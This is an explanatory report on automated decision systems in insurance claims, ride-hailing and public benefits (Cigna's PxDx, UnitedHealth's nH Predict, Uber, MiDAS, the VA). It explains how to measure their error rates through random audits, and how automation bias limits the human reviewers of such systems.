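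The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, overturning a lower court that had accepted Uber's human checks. According to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, the court also rejected Uber's attempt to withhold information about its fraud detection as a trade secret. Uber was slow to comply, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a further ruling that October ordering penalty payments of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each additional day.

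Uber did not tell the court how many of its software's accusations the reviewers had rejected. A company that really reviews such accusations should be able to give that number. The reviewers may still have done more than Uber proved.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe a system Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It handles claims for tests and treatments patients have already had, typically costing a few hundred dollars each.

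Cigna keeps a list of procedures and the diagnoses for which it accepts each one. When a claim arrives, software compares its procedure and diagnosis with the list. Cigna can pay automatically if they match, and otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

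Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the documents. That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 75 doctors over the same two months. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team that built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more medical directors.

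Cigna rejects this description. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both Cigna's case and that of the patients suing it, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another. It says that PxDx speeds up the approval of necessary care, and that medical directors see the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. It also says that its denial letters give the reasons and explain how to appeal. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company also told ProPublica that the system never stops anyone from receiving care, because the review happens after the care is given.

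The two accounts are closer than they first appear. In its filing, Cigna doesn't say that its doctors open the patient's file, and it seems to treat the codes and the policy as enough. They may be enough when a clinic has billed a test under a diagnosis that couldn't justify it, but that is less convincing when the reason for the test is in the patient's history.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test in 2021 confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled in his favour and Cigna paid. A Cigna doctor had repeated the mistake on appeal, though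 one case can't show how often PxDx was wrong.

### What the court has decided about Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of their case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At that stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how long Cigna's doctors spent on claims.

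Cigna's plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors used the system. The judge held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plans' plain wording. The Amsterdam court had reached a similar conclusion about Uber under a different law.

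The judge sided with Cigna on other points. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms entitling them to the money. He also found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Cigna's evidence was that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that there were none on record for these three. Patients evidently can't always tell what kind of review they got. Another plaintiff had received a letter mentioning PxDx in 2016, but says he learned how Cigna was using it only from the 2023 article.

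The case is still some way from trial. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, mentions nearly 2.1 million pages of documents from Cigna. It proposes that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients, and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

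In 2023, the families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth over Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They allege that a tool called nH Predict overrode doctors' decisions about care after a hospital stay, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. If so, the harm could be worse than an unpaid bill for a blood test, because a patient may have to leave a nursing facility before an appeal is over.

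UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business whose subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool, calls it a guide to what help a patient may need in the facility and at home. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the spokesperson says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

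No court has decided who is right. A judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed the contract claims to continue. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, how much the company expected to save on this kind of care, and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, but it can withhold the source code and the underlying medical guidelines. The documents it must produce could show whether employees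 were free to disagree with a prediction, which is hard to learn from the tool's design alone.

The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong or that the tool caused them. UnitedHealth made other changes when it brought in naviHealth, and it says it uses the tool only for skilled nursing facilities, not for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

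In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began.

### Why a wrong denial can be profitable

Before PxDx, Cigna had a financial reason to pay small claims, such as those for cheap tests, without reviewing them. Former executives told ProPublica that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process because a nurse and then a doctor had to handle it. PxDx lowered that cost enough to make denying small claims worthwhile.

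Write *C* for the price of the claim, *h* for the cost of issuing a denial, *a* for the share of patients who appeal, *w* for the share of appeals they win, and *k* for the cost of handling an appeal. On average, a denial saves the insurer

*C*(1 − *aw*) − *h* − *ak*.

Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. A plausible figure for *w* comes from a letter to Cigna from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress. ProPublica's report on the letter gives a reversal rate of about 80% for a group of denials of prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before treatment. Rodgers thought the figures might illustrate what happens in Cigna's commercial plans, but they did not come from those plans. The reversal rate also measures how often denials were overturned, which may differ from how often they were wrong.

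Suppose a claim is for $300 and an appeal costs $200 to handle. The insurer saves an average of $28 per denial if it reviews each one carefully at a cost of $250, and $277 if it denies claims in bulk at a cost of $1 each.

| Invented example | Careful review | Bulk denial |
|---|---|---|
| Claim not paid at first | $300 | $300 |
| Average paid out after successful appeals | −$12 | −$12 |
| Cost of issuing the denial | −$250 | −$1 |
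| Average cost of handling appeals | −$10 | −$10 |
| Average saving per denial | $28 | $277 |

A bulk denial would save almost as much, $274, even if every denial were wrong and every appeal succeeded. At the 80% success rate, about two-thirds of patients would have to appeal before bulk denials stopped saving money. An insurer that looks only at its costs therefore has little reason to find out which denials were mistakes.

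In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. At the time, it paid for every such test without review. Cigna estimated in an internal presentation that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. It also acknowledged that the change would "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, said that from a cost perspective it made sense to deny claims and "see which ones come back on appeal". He was not involved in developing PxDx.

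Muney made a reasonable case for PxDx, arguing that it blocks unnecessary or even harmful care and that everyone stands to gain when health care costs less. If most of the denied nerve tests really were pointless, a slow and expensive review of each one would also waste money. But PxDx saves money whether a denial is right or wrong, so its savings don't show whether the list is correct.

Uber probably also had more reason to catch dishonest drivers than to avoid blocking honest ones, although its internal calculations aren't public. Passengers paid too much when the software missed a dishonest driver, and they might have complained to Uber. An honest driver who was blocked lost her income, but another driver could usually take the ride.

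Lawsuits and fines can change these calculations, but slowly. The Dutch fine came six years after the French complaint, and Sterling notes that appeals often reduce or reverse such penalties. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing a class action seeking compensation for Uber's drivers. In the UnitedHealth case, the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that members paid too much for their insurance because they didn't get the claims review they were promised. If the court accepts that theory, members who never appealed a denial could also receive damages. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the rates that insurers file with the government, but the plaintiffs say it's too late.

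### Medicare's WISeR trial

The US government has built a similar incentive into a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The trial applies to original Medicare, the part that the government runs directly, which has rarely required prior authorisation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, designed the trial to run in six states for six years from January 2026. Technology companies use AI and other software to screen requests for a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as certain skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis.

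CMS pays these companies a share of what Medicare saves by not covering inappropriate care, adjusted for the quality of their work. As a safeguard, only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, and the doctor or hospital can resubmit it. But Cigna also had licensed doctors sign its denials, so WISeR's clinicians will be a real check only if they have time to read the records and can approve requests without pressure from an employer that earns more when Medicare pays less. The stakes for patients are also higher than with PxDx, because a wrong refusal can delay their treatment.

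### The five failure conditions

The table compares the companies on the five conditions that Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt shared. "Found" means a regulator or court reached that conclusion, and "reported" means journalists did, based on internal documents or accounts from former employees. "Likely" marks an inference from who bore the consequences of mistakes.

| Failure condition | MiDAS | Robodebt | Uber | Cigna | UnitedHealth |
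|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody measures errors | Apparently | Apparently | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reviewers lack time, information or authority | Yes | Yes | Found, disputed | Reported, disputed | Alleged, denied |
| Affected people are not told or cannot answer | Yes | Yes | Found, disputed | Alleged, denied | Unknown |
| Corrected cases do not change the rule | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
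| The operator gains from errors or does not bear their cost | Yes | Yes | Likely | Likely | Alleged, denied |

Most of the companies' "unknown" entries are about what happened inside the companies. Unlike Michigan's agency, none of them has published a review of its old cases. Cigna did keep detailed records of how many PxDx cases each of its medical directors handled, and it sent the directors a scorecard with those counts every month.

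## How can an organisation find out how often its system is wrong?

An organisation can count its decisions from its own logs, but to count the wrong ones, somebody has to work out the right answers. Complaints and appeals are a poor guide to the error rate. The people affected point out mistakes themselves, which may save the organisation work, but relying on their reports can make a system look much better or much worse than it is.

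### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

Suppose a system denies 100,000 claims and 10% of the denials are wrong. People appeal 5% of the wrong denials and 0.5% of the right ones. Reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong denials that reach them and 5% of the right ones.

| Invented example | Wrong denials | Right denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 500 | 450 | 950 |
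| Reversals | 450 | about 22 | about 472 |
| Denials left in place | 9,550 | about 89,978 | about 99,528 |

The overturn rate is about 50%, five times the true error rate. Fewer than 1% of people appeal, and a manager who assumed the rest had no reason to would underestimate the error rate. Appeals correct only 450 of the 10,000 errors, or 4.5%.

A much worse system can have the same overturn rate. If 53% of its denials were wrong, and 1% of people appealed whether or not their denial was right, the same reviewers would again reverse about half of the appeals.

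In general, write *e* for the error rate, *p* and *q* for the shares of wrong and right denials that people appeal, and *v* and *u* for the shares of those appeals that succeed. The overturn rate is

[*epv* + (1 − *e*)*qu*] ÷ [*ep* + (1 − *e*)*q*].

The part after the division sign is the appeal rate. An organisation usually knows its appeal rate and its overturn rate but none of the five quantities in the formula, so it can't calculate *e* from them. Appeals can give it only a minimum for *e*. If nearly all the reviewers' reversals are correct, at least about 0.5% of the denials in the table were wrong.

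*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explains why appeals give a distorted picture of how often decisions are wrong. People tend to appeal the cases they expect to win, and many with good cases lack the time or the money for a lawyer. Often only a person who was refused can appeal, so hardly anyone re-examines the approvals. The report still recommends studying appeals, because a cluster of reversals can help identify a particular issue or office that needs attention.

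Appeals can also be slow. In Michigan, the backlog of unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The state stopped making automatic fraud findings four months later.

### What the MiDAS percentages measure

Published figures for how often Michigan's MiDAS wrongly accused people of fraud range from 44% to 93%. They differ mainly because they cover different cases.

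| Result | Cases covered | Had staff handled them? |
|---|---|---|
| 8% upheld | Fraud findings that people appealed, as of February 2016 | Not stated |
| 93% reversed | 22,427 cases in the agency's first review, 2016 | No |
| 47.5% reversed | 14,454 of about 28,000 cases in its second review, by May 2017 | Yes, to some extent |
| 85% reversed | All 40,195 computer-only cases without an appeal, August 2017 | No |
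| 44% reversed | All 22,589 cases without an appeal that went to an investigator, August 2017 | Yes |

The 8% comes from the state auditor, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). WDET's *Levin* (2016) reports that the auditor found the computer wrong in more than 90% of appealed cases. This is an overturn rate, so on its own it can't show how many of the unappealed findings would have been overturned.

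The agency's first review covered findings the computer had made alone. It overturned 20,965 of them (93%) and upheld 1,462, according to the Associated Press (2017). But the system flagged 53,633 fraud cases in total, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, so the 93% rate is based on well under half of them.

The second review, described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), covered cases that the computer had identified but that later involved staff and contact with the claimant. Partway through the review, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings, or 47.5%.

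By August 2017 the reversal rate for computer-only cases had fallen from 93% to 85%. If the final total includes all the cases from the first review, the agency reversed only about three-quarters of the computer-only cases it added later. An early batch that isn't chosen at random can be a poor guide to the rest. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives a different percentage because it combines computer-only cases with others.

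Involving staff may partly explain why the error rate was 44% rather than 85%, but these figures aren't enough to establish that. The cases that went to an investigator may have differed from the others to begin with, for example by having stronger evidence. To measure the effect of involving staff, the agency would have had to choose at random which cases staff handled.

A reversal didn't always mean that the person was innocent. Most reversals in the second review involved wages averaged over a quarter. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which the agency often had difficulty getting. Some of the people it cleared may have committed fraud that it could no longer prove. The percentages also exclude fraud that MiDAS missed.

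More than four in ten findings that involved staff still failed, so staff involvement was not enough to make the findings reliable. The figures also show that the appeals had been a good warning. When nearly every finding is wrong, the error rate among appealed cases is close to the overall rate, whoever appeals. But the agency could confirm that only by looking at the cases nobody had appealed.

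### How to run a random audit

To run a random audit, an organisation lists every decision from a period, draws some by random number, and has qualified people decide them again. The share of the sample that the system got wrong is an estimate of its error rate.

The list should include approvals as well as denials. Auditors who look only at denials can find claims that were wrongly denied but not claims that were wrongly approved. When the VA's inspectors audited automated survivor benefits, they could find wrongful approvals but not wrongful denials, because the software could only approve claims.

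The auditors should not see the system's decision or score until they have made their own decision. Otherwise they may only ask whether the system's answer is defensible, which is an easier test to pass. Having two auditors decide some of the same files separately also helps. If they often disagree, the rule may be unclear, and part of the apparent error rate is a difference of opinion.

This happened with another VA system, which pays burial benefits. The software can't read a funeral bill, so it relies on what the family enters on the form. Some families ticked "no" to the question about whether they were responsible for the cost of transporting the body, then attached a bill showing that they had paid it. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025), a report by the same inspectors, found that one section of the VA's manual allowed these claims and another required staff to refuse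 them. Staff gave the inspectors conflicting answers about what they would do. The VA at first denied that the refusals were errors, then told its offices a month later that such claims could count.

Auditors also need the original documents, because if they work only from the data the software used, they will repeat any mistakes in it. VA OIG read the funeral bills in a random sample of 150 automated burial claims and estimated that 83% of claims contained an error. About 16% left families underpaid, by $1.9 million in total. The sample included only eligible claimants with a funeral bill on file, so the 83% is not the error rate for all burial claims. Most errors concerned transport. The software handled about 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances correctly.

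Ho and colleagues want auditors who know the work, have their peers' respect and are willing to judge independently. Choosing one involves a compromise, because people from inside the department usually know more than outsiders but have more reason to be lenient.

For comparison, VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimates that employees made at least one error in about 34% of 27,100 cases involving cuts to veterans' disability payments. This estimate doesn't show whether the employees are more or less accurate than the burial software, because the tasks and the definitions of error differ. A fair comparison would give both the same kind of case and judge them by the same standard.

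### How many cases to check

Suppose an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of this is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. If 300 decisions are checked and none is wrong, that limit is about 1%.

When a sample does contain errors, the estimate has a margin on both sides. The table gives approximate 95% ranges.

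| Cases checked | Upper limit if none are wrong | Range if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4% to 16% |
| 300 | 1% | 7% to 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8% to 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9% to 11% |

The limits are valid only if the auditors recognise the errors in the cases they check. They hardly depend on the total number of decisions, so checking 300 cases gives about as precise an estimate for a system that makes ten million decisions as for one that makes 100,000.

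In the example of 100,000 denials, a random sample of 300 would contain about 30 wrong ones, giving an estimated error rate of about 10%. The estimate from the 950 appeals was 50%. At half an hour per file, the audit would take 150 hours, or about a month of one person's work. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many cases.

### Errors that a simple random sample can miss

Some errors leave no evidence for an auditor to find. A bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether the payment was legitimate, because its records end there. Where a mistake would do little harm, the bank could let through a small random share of the payments it would normally block and check how many turn out to be fraudulent. Otherwise it has to contact customers and investigate.

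The VA's burial software also made errors that a sample of denials would have missed. In an estimated 4,700 claims, 38% of the total, it made no decision about transport costs and the letter to the family didn't mention them, so the family had no refusal to appeal. The inspectors found these cases because they checked each decision against what it should have covered.

Rare errors are a problem when each one is very harmful. Suppose a system causes one wrongful arrest in every 10,000 decisions. A random sample of 300 decisions would include no wrongful arrests 97% of the time, and it would take 30,000 decisions without one to show that the rate was below one in 10,000. It makes more sense to investigate every arrest that follows a flag from the system, and to run invented cases with known answers through it.

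The error rate alone also doesn't measure how much harm the mistakes cause. If 1% of decisions are wrong and each mistake costs someone €20, the average harm is €0.20 per decision. If 0.01% are wrong and each mistake costs €50,000, the average is €5.

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose a system is wrong in 1% of 95,000 ordinary cases and 21% of 5,000 cases involving people with irregular incomes. Its overall error rate is 2%. A random sample of 300 cases would include only about 15 from the smaller group, and even if all 15 decisions were right, the group's error rate could still be as high as 18%.

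Auditors usually solve this with a stratified sample, drawing a set number of cases from each group. The VA Office of Inspector General did this for survivor benefits because its early tests suggested more mistakes when the veteran had died of high blood pressure. An ordinary sample of 160 would have included about 19 such claims, so the inspectors drew 80 of them and 80 others. Each high blood pressure claim then represented about 13 claims and each of the others about 94, so the inspectors had to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

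Reviewers found nine payment errors, which implies an overall error rate between about 1.5% and 9%, with 90% confidence. The VA complained that the report did not explain how the two groups compared. The published estimates are consistent with roughly five errors in the high blood pressure group and four in the other, far too few to show that either group had a higher error rate.

Ho and colleagues warn that when auditors use stratified samples, staff may take more care with the kinds of case they expect auditors to pick, and less with everything else.

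### When the data or the rules change

An audit describes only the period it covers, and a system's error rate can change afterwards. This change is called drift, and it often happens because the data or the law has changed while the software has stayed the same. If a tax office starts reporting income monthly instead of yearly, for example, a program that worked well in December may make thousands of mistakes in January.

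The burial benefits case shows how this can happen even with two years' notice. In January 2021 Congress passed a law that let more families claim the cost of transporting a veteran's body, starting in January 2023. The VA office in charge asked for a software update in August 2022, but both the office and the VA's lawyers had overlooked how far the law extended. The lawyers pointed this out in March 2023, and the corrected rules went live that August. In the meantime, the software refused claims it should have passed to an employee. The VA identified about 5,600 claims it might have wrongly refused and resolved the last of them in February 2024.

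The VA was already checking automated burial decisions every month, but its March 2023 report was the first to record the new error, after lawyers had explained the law. Before then, the checkers probably had no reason to count these refusals as mistakes. An audit can catch this kind of error only if someone updates the auditors' instructions as well as the software.

The March report found errors of some kind in nine of 45 claims. If the VA drew those claims at random, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 10% to 35%. Even so, a small regular sample can detect a large change. Suppose a system is normally wrong 2% of the time. Auditors check 100 random cases a month and investigate whenever they find six or more errors. They would have a false alarm in fewer than 2% of months. If the error rate jumped to 10%, they would have a 94% chance of noticing within the first month.

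More frequent checks after a change in the law, the data or the software would catch problems sooner. Regular sampling will matter even more if the VA replaces fixed rules with generative AI, because an auditor who finds a mistake may no longer be able to trace it to a faulty rule. In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Thomas (2026) says that the VA is exploring generative AI for tasks including preliminary decisions on disability claims, and warns that the technology's lack of transparency could make errors harder to detect.

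### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

A large random sample can still give a misleading answer if the auditors use a narrow definition of error. The best evidence comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' appeals against VA decisions. Human judges decide its cases, but it had to measure the quality of tens of thousands of decisions a year.

The Board set up a quality review programme in 1998. Staff lawyers checked a random sample of about 5% of draft decisions and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error. The Board calculated an accuracy rate from the results. For over a decade, it told Congress and the public that the rate was between 91% and 95%, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019).

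Because the lawyers checked a random selection of drafts, researchers could test whether the checks did any good. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), compared checked and unchecked decisions using records of more than 500,000 cases. If the lawyers were fixing serious errors, the decisions they checked should have led to fewer appeals, and the court above the Board should have sent fewer of them back. The checked decisions did no better. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper by the same four researchers, also found no appreciable effect.

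The court sent back nearly three-quarters of the decisions that the lawyers had passed as error-free and that veterans then appealed. This overturn rate is weaker evidence than the random comparison, because it depends on which veterans chose to appeal.

The companion paper suggests that the programme was ineffective by design. Every error the lawyers recorded lowered the Board's reported accuracy rate, so measuring accuracy conflicted with correcting mistakes. David Ames, one of the researchers, had run the quality review office. He told Stanford News that its lawyers were producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

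The GAO found similar problems in a later review. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, explains that the Board's checkers counted only errors they considered "undebatable". In the 2022 financial year, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under the newer of the Board's two appeal systems, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. The Board calculates that a year's sample gives a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. A larger sample would have reduced that margin, but the rate would still have left out any errors the checkers considered debatable.

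Over the previous three years, the court had sent back about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed. About three-quarters of the reasons for sending them back concerned inadequate explanations, which don't necessarily mean that the veteran should have won. The Board pointed out that the court rarely reversed its decisions outright, and that many cases went back by agreement without a judge examining them. Court officials replied that the VA generally acknowledges a factual or legal error, or a need for more information, in such agreements. The 91.9% was therefore probably too high, but neither it nor the 80% measures how often the Board reached the wrong outcome.

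The Board's records were weak too. One official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error counts for two of the four years the GAO examined. The Board also didn't track whether judges corrected the errors that the lawyers reported to them.

The research had some influence. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) reports that the Administrative Conference of the United States, which had commissioned the report by Ho, Marcus and Ray, advised federal agencies in December 2021 to consider quality assurance systems. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a web page that tracks its recommendations, reports that since the GAO's review, the Board has had more than one official calculate the accuracy rate and has required judges to say in writing whether they are addressing an error. The Board rejected a recommendation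 to study how consistently its judges decide cases, arguing that this could threaten their independence. In December 2025 the GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open.

There is little sign so far that the court is returning fewer decisions to the Board. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, a 2026 analysis from a law firm that represents veterans, says the court still returns about 80% of the Board decisions it reviews. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Board to report each year on what contributes to these returns. The bill reached the committee stage in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025* (2025).

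## How well do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes, but often far fewer than their employers expect. Seeing the machine's answer can bias a reviewer towards it, and reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions. Results vary widely between settings. In one experiment, even very experienced radiologists misjudged most of the mammograms for which a computer suggested the wrong answer. In Pennsylvania, child-protection workers often still investigated families whose risk scores were too low because of a software fault.

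### Why a second check is not independent

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and 2,000 are wrong. A reviewer who works through each file without seeing the machine's answer catches 90% of the errors and misses 200. If she sees the answer first and catches only 40%, she misses 1,200. A manager who had tested her without the machine's answers would expect her to miss 200, a sixth of the actual number.

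Multiplying two miss rates can lead to the same overconfidence. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a hypothetical person who misses 20% of hazards working alongside an AI that misses 40%, and calculates that together they would miss 8%. This is correct only if the person also misses 20% of the hazards the AI missed. If she misses half of those, the pair misses 20% of all hazards, no better than she does alone. The paper mentions complacency as a risk, but its 8% figure doesn't account for it.

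People and machines also make the same mistakes when they rely on the same records and rules. Michigan's staff averaged wages over a quarter, as MiDAS did, so hiding the software's finding from them would have prevented few of their mistakes.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. In the example, 98,000 decisions were right before the review, so the reviewer can do a lot of damage by overturning even a small share of them.

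| Invented example | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, spoils 0.5% | 1,800 | 490 | 690 |
| Catches 40%, spoils 0.5% | 800 | 490 | 1,690 |
| Catches 40%, spoils 1% | 800 | 980 | 2,180 |

In the last row, the review leaves more wrong decisions than the machine made. In general, write *e* for the machine's error rate, *c* for the share of wrong decisions the reviewer corrects and *d* for the share of right decisions she spoils. The error rate after review is

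*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*d*.

When 2% of a system's decisions are wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors still adds more errors than she removes if she wrongly changes more than about 0.8% of the correct decisions. For a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors, that threshold is about 1.8%.

### Automation bias and anchoring

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias can lead reviewers to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or miss what the system didn't flag (errors of omission). An official might uphold a fraud flag even though a payslip in the file explains the gap in income. She might also accept a forged payslip that the system didn't flag, but that she would have questioned if she had checked the claim from scratch.

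Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Someone who would have estimated 20% might say 30% after a computer shows her 40%. The computer's answer has influenced her estimate even though she rejected it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

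The AI helped on average, reducing the experts' average error in estimating the share of tumour cells from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But it also led to new mistakes. One form of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so it matters whether an estimate falls on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert followed the AI from the correct side to the wrong one, while in 29 others an expert followed it from the wrong side to the correct one.

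The 7% understates how often a wrong AI misled people, because the AI was right for many of the 560 estimates. But experts can give different answers when they see the same image twice, so some of the 38 might have changed their minds without the AI.

Anchoring affected far more of the estimates. In a statistical model of the experts' final answers, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. Moving towards a second opinion is often sensible, but the experts did so even when the AI's figure was inaccurate, though less strongly.

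*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

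| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another experiment, where 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses, wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without it.

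Experiments may exaggerate automation bias if participants have little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own job, the evidence was much weaker or absent.

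*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial that compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classification program could barely tell the two sets apart, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's conclusions. The comparison doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed a mistake in those conclusions.

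### Rare errors, little time and fading skills

People who watch for a rare problem miss a larger share of cases as the problem becomes rarer and as their watch gets longer. They also check a system less when it seldom fails. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) traces these findings through decades of research on attention and automation. Training may not be enough to prevent such misses. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a 2013 paper by Wolfe and colleagues on newly trained airport screeners, who also missed rare targets.

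A reviewer who opens 200 files a day will see four mistakes a day if 2% of the files are wrong, but only one a week if 0.1% are. After several days without finding a mistake, she may reasonably expect the next file to be fine, and she will nearly always be right. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who use AI agents, said: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

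A more accurate machine can be the better choice even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its mistakes. If the number of errors in 10,000 decisions falls from 200 to 10, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the number of mistakes that get through still drops from 40 to six. But she now catches only four of the 10 errors, so an employer who relies on her to stop a rare disaster has little protection.

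In the pathology experiment, time pressure made mistakes larger but not more frequent. Experts followed the AI from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side in 19 of 280 estimates with the ten-second limit and 19 of 280 without it. Their average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. They also gave the AI's figure more weight under the limit. Rosbach and colleagues note that other studies disagree about whether time pressure increases reliance on automation, and that a countdown differs from the pressure of a heavy caseload.

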